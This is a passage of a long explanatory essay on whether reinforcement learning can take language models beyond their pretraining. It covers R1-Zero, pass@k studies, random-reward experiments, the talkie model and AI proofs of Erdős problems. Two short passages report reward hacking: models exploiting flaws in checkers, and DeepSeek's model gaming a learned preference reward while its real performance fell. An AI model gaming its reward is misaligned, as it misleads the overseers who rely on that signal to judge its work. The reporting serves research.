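The Minecraft researchers could simplify the controls and mark out the route to a diamond. A language model that starts from random weights has no such help, and almost everything it writes is nonsense. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it had trained further using only reinforcement learning. Developers normally train a base model on human-written example answers before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step. R1-Zero is therefore a fairly direct test of Karpathy's claim that pretraining gives later learning something to build on.

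### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers left out the example answers because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Since a base model only continues text, they placed each question inside a short script. The script describes an assistant who thinks a problem through and then answers, with markers around each part, and breaks off where the assistant is about to reply. It contains no advice on how to reason.

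A program graded every response. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the markers. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

The update rule is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes 16 responses to the same question, and each response gets an advantage, A, that depends on how the others did:

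A = (reward of this response − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose two of the 16 are right, and ignore the reward for format. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each right response has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the 16 responses, of

min(ratio × A, clipped ratio × A) − β × drift.

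The ratio is the current network's probability of giving the response, divided by the response's probability when the model wrote it. Raising the ratio increases the objective when A is positive, and lowering it does so when A is negative. Clipping holds the ratio within a fixed range, so a single batch of responses cannot change the network too much. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, as AlphaStar's penalty did, but much more loosely. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, whereas AlphaStar's reference was always the network trained on human games.

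Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. That makes about 5.3 million responses, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. DeepSeek used 512 processors for about 198 hours and puts the cost at $202,000, not counting the pretraining. Laboratories have since spent far more on reinforcement learning.

### From 15.6 to 77.9 per cent

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. When the model answered each problem 16 times and submitted its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent. Its responses grew steadily longer during training. Both length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

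The contest took place before July 2024, when the base model's training text ends, so the model could have seen the problems. DeepSeek had removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but the method misses paraphrases. The Chinese national mathematics olympiad of 2024 is a cleaner test because it came after the cut-off. R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent on it, while DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model with conventional training, scored 43.2 per cent.

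The "Zero" in the name means only that the model was trained without example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a great deal of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The improvement might therefore have come from bringing out a style of reasoning that the base model had already read. To check, the developers repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 18.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for the conventionally trained version. Copied reasoning therefore cannot explain the whole effect, although the final scores were far below R1-Zero's.

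DeepSeek also tried the method on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but it consistently failed. Their responses grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights, so the developers concluded that size matters. But it also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no larger than the smaller of the two models on which it failed. This suggests that the amount of mathematics in the pretraining text matters too. Patel had cited no experiment for his claim that reinforcement learning needs a human prior. These failures are some evidence for it, since the same reward and update rule worked on some pretrained models and not on others.

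### The odds without pretraining

A calculation shows why nobody starts this kind of training from random weights. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the answer, with its markers, takes ten. A network that chooses tokens at random produces that particular answer with a probability of

(1 ÷ 100,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰.

A model without pretraining would need roughly as many tries to earn a reward as there are atoms in the Earth, and R1-Zero's whole training run contained 5.3 million. A base model that is right 15 per cent of the time earns a reward about once in seven tries. GRPO learns by comparing the responses in a group, so a group of 16 wrong answers gives it nothing to compare. At 15 per cent accuracy, a group of 16 contains 2.4 right answers on average, and only about 7 per cent of groups contain none.

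The 10⁻⁵⁰ figure exaggerates the problem in one respect. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a network that already knew the format and guessed at random would be right once in a thousand tries, which is frequent enough for reinforcement learning to start. But it would learn very little mathematics, because a lucky guess involves no working, and the reward would only make the network more likely to repeat that number for that question. When a pretrained model gets the right answer, it has usually written some relevant working first, so the reward reinforces the working along with the answer.

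### Whether the base model could already do it

R1-Zero's developers described its stopping to recheck its work as a behavior that emerged in training. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, and "wait" hardly appeared until after step 4,000. Yue, Chen and colleagues asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) whether such training adds abilities or only brings out those the base model already has.

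They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on each try is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. So pass@1 reflects how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 reflects whether it can solve them at all.

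In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
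| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a new problem in one try, but with 256 tries the base model did slightly better than the trained one. After step 150, most of the gain was on the training problems, which looks like memorisation. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

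They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already write, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They attribute this to pretraining, which both enables and restricts the search. Nearly every response that departs from what the base model would write is nonsense and gets no reward, so training only strengthens responses like those the base model already writes. They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which started without pretraining and kept improving with no obvious limit.

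An example from the paper shows that a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, could recheck its work before any reinforcement learning. Asked how many of 900 residents own all four of a list of items, it got a negative number, noted that this was impossible, and started again. Its second attempt led to a contradiction and its third to the right answer, 73. The researchers picked this response from 2,048 samples, so it is far from typical.

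The evidence that the range narrows is weaker than the evidence that it does not grow. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, the score with 256 tries rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent during the same training run before falling to 95.4, and three of the five other algorithms the team compared slightly beat the base model on the new problems. Lucky guesses also inflate scores over many tries. Someone who guessed AIME answers at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. To check for this, the researchers removed AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the working behind the rarest successes on the rest. The base model had valid working for five of six such problems and the trained model for four of six. This is reassuring, but six problems is a very small sample.

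Getting a right answer somewhere in 256 tries is also only useful to someone who can recognise it. Reliability can amount to a new ability in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million tries. At 95 per cent a step, it succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. On this view, training that only sharpens existing skills would still let a model do many things that the base model could not do in practice.

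Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's responses, did raise scores at every number of tries. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored clearly higher than its base version after imitating R1's responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar result for a model with 32 billion weights, which scored 47.0 per cent on AIME after its own reinforcement learning and 72.6 per cent after imitating R1. Imitation worked better in both cases, but the skill being imitated had come from a larger model's reinforcement learning.

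### When random rewards also raise the score

If the base model already has the ability, the content of the reward might hardly matter. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty reward signals, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

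Random rewards make some responses more likely and others less likely, and these effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggested that the clipping step in the update rule upsets this balance and favours what the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

Later work cast doubt on the gains, which mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse. The test problems may also have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Alibaba's report on the model acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and test problems in MATH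 are very similar. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A rival account holds that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models from other families improve too. The experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models, so *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) used random rewards to measure what a model holds before reinforcement learning. The researchers trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the tokens gave a sharply different result from using the tokens alone, and the same was true for a Qwen and a Llama model. Two versions of the starting model also responded differently to identical training responses. The researchers think the prompt can call up useful behaviour,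 which some of the random updates then strengthen.

The random-reward results are evidence that a rise in a test score may come almost entirely from the prior. A rise on a test older than the model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from ground truth. R1-Zero's result on the Chinese olympiad is harder to dismiss this way, but DeepSeek did not run a version with random rewards.

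The cold-start problem applies to cheating as well as to skill. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the checker only if it sometimes writes a response that triggers the flaw, so the prior also influences which flaws reinforcement learning can find. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama-3.1-8B resisted this kind of cheating even when researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

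### Training at the edge of what a model can do

Some researchers objected that Yue and colleagues had tested the wrong problems or had not trained for long enough. Yue's run in the table above lasted 450 steps and used a kind of mathematics that is common on the internet. Liu and colleagues developed ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, and reported large gains on artificial reasoning tasks where base models do badly. Their result is a fair reply to the general claim that reinforcement learning cannot add abilities, but it does not show that longer training caused the gains, because the tasks changed as well.

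Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, separated these possibilities by controlling all of the models' training data. They trained small networks of 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic stories, such as ones about the numbers of animals in different parts of a zoo. The pretraining stories took 2 to 10 operations to solve. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a response as correct only if every step was right.

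Reinforcement learning on these networks produced both of the disputed results. On stories with 2 to 10 operations, it improved the first try but not the score over 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the researchers rewarded the networks on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, the score over 128 tries also rose, even on stories with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored almost nothing. The largest gain was 42 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the edge of competence, where problems are hard for the model but not out of reach. They advise developers to choose problems that a model fails on one try but solves at least once in many, and to choose new ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from June 2026, also argues that the right order of problems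 can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

A further experiment tested how much pretraining is enough. The pretraining text consisted mostly of stories in one setting, with up to 20 operations. Any stories in a second setting had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, the networks never learned to handle it. At 1 per cent, they learned to solve even its 20-operation stories.

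The threshold fits the cold-start account, in which the prior needs to contain only the pieces of a skill and reinforcement learning can then combine them. It also weakens the idea that pretraining sets a fixed ceiling. Recent work in mathematics bears on whether the same process can reach results that no person has found. However, the experiment used tiny networks on artificial arithmetic tasks, and a computer program wrote all their text. It therefore shows that a prior covering the basics is valuable, but not that the prior has to come from people.

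The researchers also tested mid-training, in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but on text close to the problems it will meet in reinforcement learning. With total computation held fixed, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest stories. Using a fifth of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best first-try results on stories with 11 to 14 operations, while the hardest stories needed a much larger share. Mid-training was the efficient way to learn what the text already showed, and reinforcement learning became more valuable on problems further from that text.

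### Whether a model of people can be a prior

Sutton's objection that a language model cannot have a prior because it has no ground truth does not depend on any of these scores. He traces the problem to the lack of a goal. Without one, he told Patel, no reply is better than another. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton added that a language model is never surprised, because nothing in it changes when a user's response differs from what it would have expected.

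This is largely right as a description of pretraining alone. The base model's 15.6 per cent on AIME was a by-product of learning what people write, and nothing in that training distinguished true answers from plausible ones. But Sutton also told Patel that reinforcement learning can have prior knowledge, including knowledge that people provide about the right thing to do, because reward makes it possible to check that knowledge. R1-Zero meets that condition because its developers gave it a goal and a way to check whether its answers were right.

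The mathematics supports calling the base model a prior in the ordinary statistical sense. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift from the base model, the best possible result is known exactly:

new probability of a response ∝ base model's probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Here the factor depends on the reward. With β at 0.5, a right answer's weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, so a base model that is right 15 per cent of the time becomes right 57 per cent of the time. A response with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. If every response earns the same reward, the probabilities don't change, which is Sutton's point that a prior is useless without a goal. R1-Zero did not follow this formula closely, because DeepSeek kept updating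 its reference copy and used a tiny β, but the base model still served as the prior.

GRPO also has a rough equivalent of surprise. The advantage compares a response's reward with the average for the same question, so an answer that scores better than the model's usual attempts changes the weights most. This happens only in training, so Sutton's complaint that a model learns nothing from its users after release also applies to R1-Zero.

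Problems at DeepSeek also support his insistence on ground truth. No program could check answers for writing and general helpfulness, so the company trained another model to predict which response people would prefer. The language model learned to exploit it, and in one run the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek limited this kind of reward to the last 400 steps of training for R1, the version it built for general use, and went back to human examples for tasks that had no reliable check.

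Patel's other reply is that next-token prediction is already reinforcement learning, with an episode one token long. A small calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose the model picks a token at random from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the one the writer used. If p is the probability it gave the writer's token, the average change to the weights is proportional to

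p × gradient of log p,

while pretraining uses the gradient of log p without the p in front. Both push the weights in the same direction, but the reinforcement learner moves p times as far. When a token's probability is one in 100,000, it learns from that token 100,000 times more slowly, since it must first guess the token before it can be rewarded. Pretraining avoids the cold-start problem because the text supplies the answer, and the comparison leaves this out.

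The two methods also produce different models. Suppose writers continue a sentence one way 60 per cent of the time and another way 40 per cent of the time. A model rewarded for each match does best by always choosing the first. Pretraining teaches a model to produce both in those proportions. Reinforcement learning needs that variety later, because the less common continuation may be the one that solves the problem. Patel's argument that a model of people helps a system start learning from ground truth does not depend on his comparison, and it is much better supported.

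### One bit for a long answer

Patel makes a point in Sutton's favour about how little each episode teaches. He writes that a language model rewarded only for outcomes learns "O(1) bits per episode", which means about one bit however long the episode is, and it may run to tens of thousands of tokens. If the chance of success is p, the average information in learning whether an attempt succeeded is

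−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The information in a right-or-wrong reward peaks at one bit, when the probability p of a correct answer is a half. It is 0.61 bits at 15 per cent and effectively zero at 10⁻⁵⁰, which is the cold-start problem expressed in bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right (roughly 0.7 megabytes). If each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining had carried just one bit, pretraining would have supplied almost three million times as much.

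Reinforcement learning can teach a system a lot from few bits of reward, so R1-Zero could have learned much from it. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and became the strongest Go player in the world after 4.9 million games, each of which gave it only one result. It could learn so much from so few bits because it had the rules of Go and used search to find a better move at each turn. DeepSeek tried the same kind of tree search, but reports that there were too many possible continuations and that it could not train a good enough value function to guide the search.

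Checking the steps is another way to get more out of each attempt. Zhang and colleagues could do this because their program had generated every story along with its correct working. Rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised first-try scores by 4 to 5 per cent on stories with 15 to 20 operations. DeepSeek had tried using a model to judge the steps of ordinary reasoning, but gave up because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and because using a model as the judge encourages cheating.

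Patel compares models with animals, which learn from everything they see on the way to a reward. DreamerV3's world model similarly learned from every image in Minecraft. The obvious equivalent for a language model is to train it on all the text it encounters while it works, including error messages and users' replies. Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest version of this does not work well. He suggests letting a model decide when to train on something, and using reinforcement learning to reward it when the training helps.

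## Whether models started on human text can go beyond it

R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems that people had already solved. Sutton's case against imitation, as Patel restates it, also covers problems nobody has solved. In this argument, pretraining teaches a model what a person would say next, so it comes to rely on concepts people already have. Patel's example is a language model trained on data from 1900, which "wouldn't be able to come up with relativity from scratch".

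### What the claim rules out

Any language model can write a sentence that nobody has written before, so the claim has to be about ideas. It also cannot mean that a new idea has no chance of appearing. A model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

A language model assigns every text a probability greater than zero, so a model trained on text from 1900 gives some probability even to Einstein's 1905 paper. Anyone who claims that such a model could never write the paper must therefore mean that the probability is so small that no realistic amount of later training would raise it enough.

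Whether that is right depends on what makes a problem hard. If a long proof uses the same steps as easier problems, reinforcement learning on those problems can make each step reliable, and the whole proof then becomes likely even if the model almost never wrote it at first. But if the proof needs a single strange step that the model takes once in ten billion tries and that no easier problem requires, reinforcement learning has no partial progress to reward. If imitation does limit what models can do, the limit should appear with ideas that can't be built up from parts that earn rewards by themselves.

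Relativity is a mixed case, because most of its parts were already in print but the last step went against what nearly everyone wrote. By 1900 physicists had published the equations for light and the results of an 1887 experiment that found no sign of the Earth's motion in light's speed. Einstein then treated the constant speed of light as a basic principle and gave up the idea of one time shared by everybody.

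Patel doesn't answer the relativity example directly. He replies that arguments from first principles prove little, and that current models have in any case had a lot of reinforcement learning against ground truth.

### A language model that stops in 1930

Researchers have begun to build models like the one Patel imagined, though with later cut-off dates. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used only text from before 1931 because works up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. They know of no larger model of this kind, but name Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis as similar projects.

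Keeping later text out proved difficult. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers trained a classifier to spot phrases that were too recent, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The version with 13 billion weights learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some later science may have slipped in too, so if talkie came up with a later discovery, the researchers would first have to rule out that it was in the training text.

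Their most informative test used the programming language Python, which was created about sixty years after the cut-off. They showed models a few Python functions as examples, asked them to write new ones, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models trained on old text improved slowly as they grew, but did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes code. Every correct program from the models trained on old text was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

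The best of these answers involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that reverses it. In the cipher, y is at position 24 (counting a as 0), and

(24 + 5) mod 26 = 3, which is d.

To decode d, the function must subtract: (3 − 5) mod 26 = 24, which gives y again. talkie copied the original function and changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the model had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character. Shifting letters back to decode a message was also an old idea by 1930, so talkie was using a familiar concept in unfamiliar notation.

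The test is weak evidence about what more capable models could do. talkie's training text is about 58 times smaller than Llama 3's, and much of it comes from poor scans. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and computation, but on text from the web. talkie scored lower than the twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. The two performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

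They have also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events are to talkie. Surprise rises after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. To test scientific discovery, they suggest checking whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its cut-off, such as the helicopter patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936. They quote a harder version from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They don't report trying either test.

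So far, the work on talkie tests what pretraining and in-context learning can do without much help. The researchers later used reinforcement learning, with a modern Claude model as the judge, to make talkie follow instructions, not to reward working programs or correct physics. Patel's reply to Sutton concerns a model that goes on to learn from ground truth. Testing that reply would require training a model like talkie the way R1-Zero was trained, on problems whose answers a program can check.

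### Problems that nobody had solved

In mathematics, researchers can instead test a current model on an unsolved problem. The model does not need an old training cut-off, because no text contains the answer.

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned 68 of them into a test for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 that were still open, and required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. (Strictly, the 68 are conjectures covering 65 problems.)

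A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the others solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the cost exceeded the limit because its prices turned out to be about twice what the researchers had assumed.

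They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | What Erdős and his colleagues had asked | Astra's answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If no two subsets of n whole numbers have the same sum, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a graph that is very nearly two-colourable still need infinitely many colours, however small the departure? | No | 6 of 6 |
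| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers involve many more primes than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Does every fractional growth rate from n up to n² occur for some type of graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The researchers spent more than $220,000 in total, most of it on the extra attempts. These included 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, and none succeeded. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

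Two of Astra's answers went against what Erdős had expected. One was to problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which he called perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 qualifies, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Mathematicians had brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ for large sets, and Erdős believed that some such fraction of 2ⁿ was the limit. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes. A model that could only repeat what people believed about this problem would have tried to prove Erdős's conjecture.

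People still contributed a great deal to the results. They posed the questions and wrote Lean's library of definitions and theorems. The Lean statements of 50 of the 68 conjectures came from an open-source collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Adamczewski and Bloom had AI write the other 18, and Bloom checked that these matched the original problems. Models could also search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, though a similar collection had made no difference in an earlier test. Patel makes a similar complaint in his version of Sutton's argument, describing the tasks used for reinforcement learning as playgrounds that people have furnished, in which a model learns the skills they chose.

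### How the proof of problem 548 works

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may not contain a significant new idea, because an old idea that nobody had tried can be enough. The proof of problem 548 is short enough to check for one.

A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops, such as a path or a star. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n ÷ 2 edges contains every tree on k points. For 12 points and five-point trees, the limit is 18 edges. Three separate groups of four points, with every possible edge inside each group, have 18 edges and contain no five-point tree. If the conjecture is right, any graph with 12 points and 19 edges contains every five-point tree. It is easy to prove that twice as many edges as the limit are enough, and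 mathematicians had proved the conjecture itself in many special cases.

Astra's proof counts the same set of things in two ways. Write the n points in some order, v₁ to vₙ, and mark a later point, vⱼ, that shares an edge with v₁. Now count every possible combination of an ordering and a mark. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and the number of possible marks is then the number of its edges. Adding up the edges at every point counts each edge twice, so a graph with m edges has

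2m × (n − 1)! combinations.

For the second count, choose a tree on k points and pick one of its points as the root. Let C be the number of combinations in which the points from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of the tree with its root at v₁. The proof then shows, by building the tree up step by step, that

2m × (n − 1)! ≤ C + (k − 2) × n!.

There are n! orderings, so the last term allows an average of k − 2 exceptions for each. The smallest interesting case, a path of three points with its middle as the root, shows why. The copy exists as soon as v₁ has two neighbours in the list up to vⱼ, so the only mark that fails is v₁'s first neighbour. This gives one exception per ordering, which equals k − 2 in this case.

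If the graph contains no copy of the tree, C is zero. Dividing both sides by 2 × (n − 1)! then gives m ≤ (k − 2)n ÷ 2, so any graph with more edges must contain the tree. With 12 points and five-point trees, the limit is 18, as expected.

Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It uses orderings, induction and counting one thing in two ways, all standard tools of combinatorics. The new part is the choice of what to count, which specialists had missed for over sixty years. That is a real discovery, but it required only concepts that a combinatorics student would know. Accepting the proof also doesn't require mathematicians to give up something they all assumed, as physicists had to do to accept relativity.

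Bloom judged Astra's disproof of problem 1 similarly. The disproof builds its sets of numbers from a sequence of matrices, and he found the argument more natural after recasting it in terms of lattices, another established idea. He considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects people to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier work. His summaries of all five are placeholders until mathematicians write fuller accounts.

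Other experts have disagreed about the originality of AI proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* spoke of "original ingenious ideas". The proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The model could cite that result in a few words because people had already proved it.

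OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, was received less favourably. Experts told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had at first said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A proof checker such as Lean can't settle this complaint, because it can confirm that a proof is correct but not where its ideas came from.

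### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers about one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

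The result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on one vertical line. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a region that narrows with height, but OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that a strip of constant width contains none. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a person who had done this would immediately win a Fields Medal. This was one of the few results for which OpenAI departed from its standard procedure.

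The release has held up unevenly:

- About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on human checking.
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mowshowitz notes that none of the three had a Lean proof.
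- OpenAI has since corrected other manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors that may be serious.

Even a Lean proof can leave doubt about what a paper has shown. In September OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge,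 also accused OpenAI of having access to their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the accusation is true, the solution is weaker evidence that a model can go beyond what people have told it.

One case suggests that models can go beyond human text. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that in December outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, found that an OpenAI proof also settled a harder question about the complexity of Boolean circuits than the one the model had worked on. Nobody had asked the model the harder question, so nobody could have fed it the answer. But people had to recognise that the proof settled it. This fits the mathematician Daniel Litt's remark that finding the right statements is often much harder in his own work than proving them. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model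 also chose some of the questions, because these were so specialised. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

### How much came from reinforcement learning

The models that produced these proofs had been through both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI has published results for the same models before reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much each stage contributed, as Yue and colleagues tried to do for smaller models.

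The history of the field suggests that pretraining alone would not have been enough. About five years ago, an OpenAI model that had started from human text and was then trained on thousands of basic arithmetic problems scored 55 per cent on a test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes much of the progress since then to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. But pretraining also grew enormously over those years, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

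OpenAI said in September that its internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This would be good evidence that training after pretraining can take a model beyond human text if OpenAI had also shown how the model did on the same problems at the start of the month.

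The results refute the simplest version of the ceiling claim, that a model that starts by imitating people can never prove what people have not. A ceiling may still exist further up. The Go researchers could compare a program that started from human games with one that did not. Nobody has a mathematics system of similar ability that learned without human text, so it is unknown how much further such a system might go, or whether it would get anywhere at all.

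### Mathematics and the physical world

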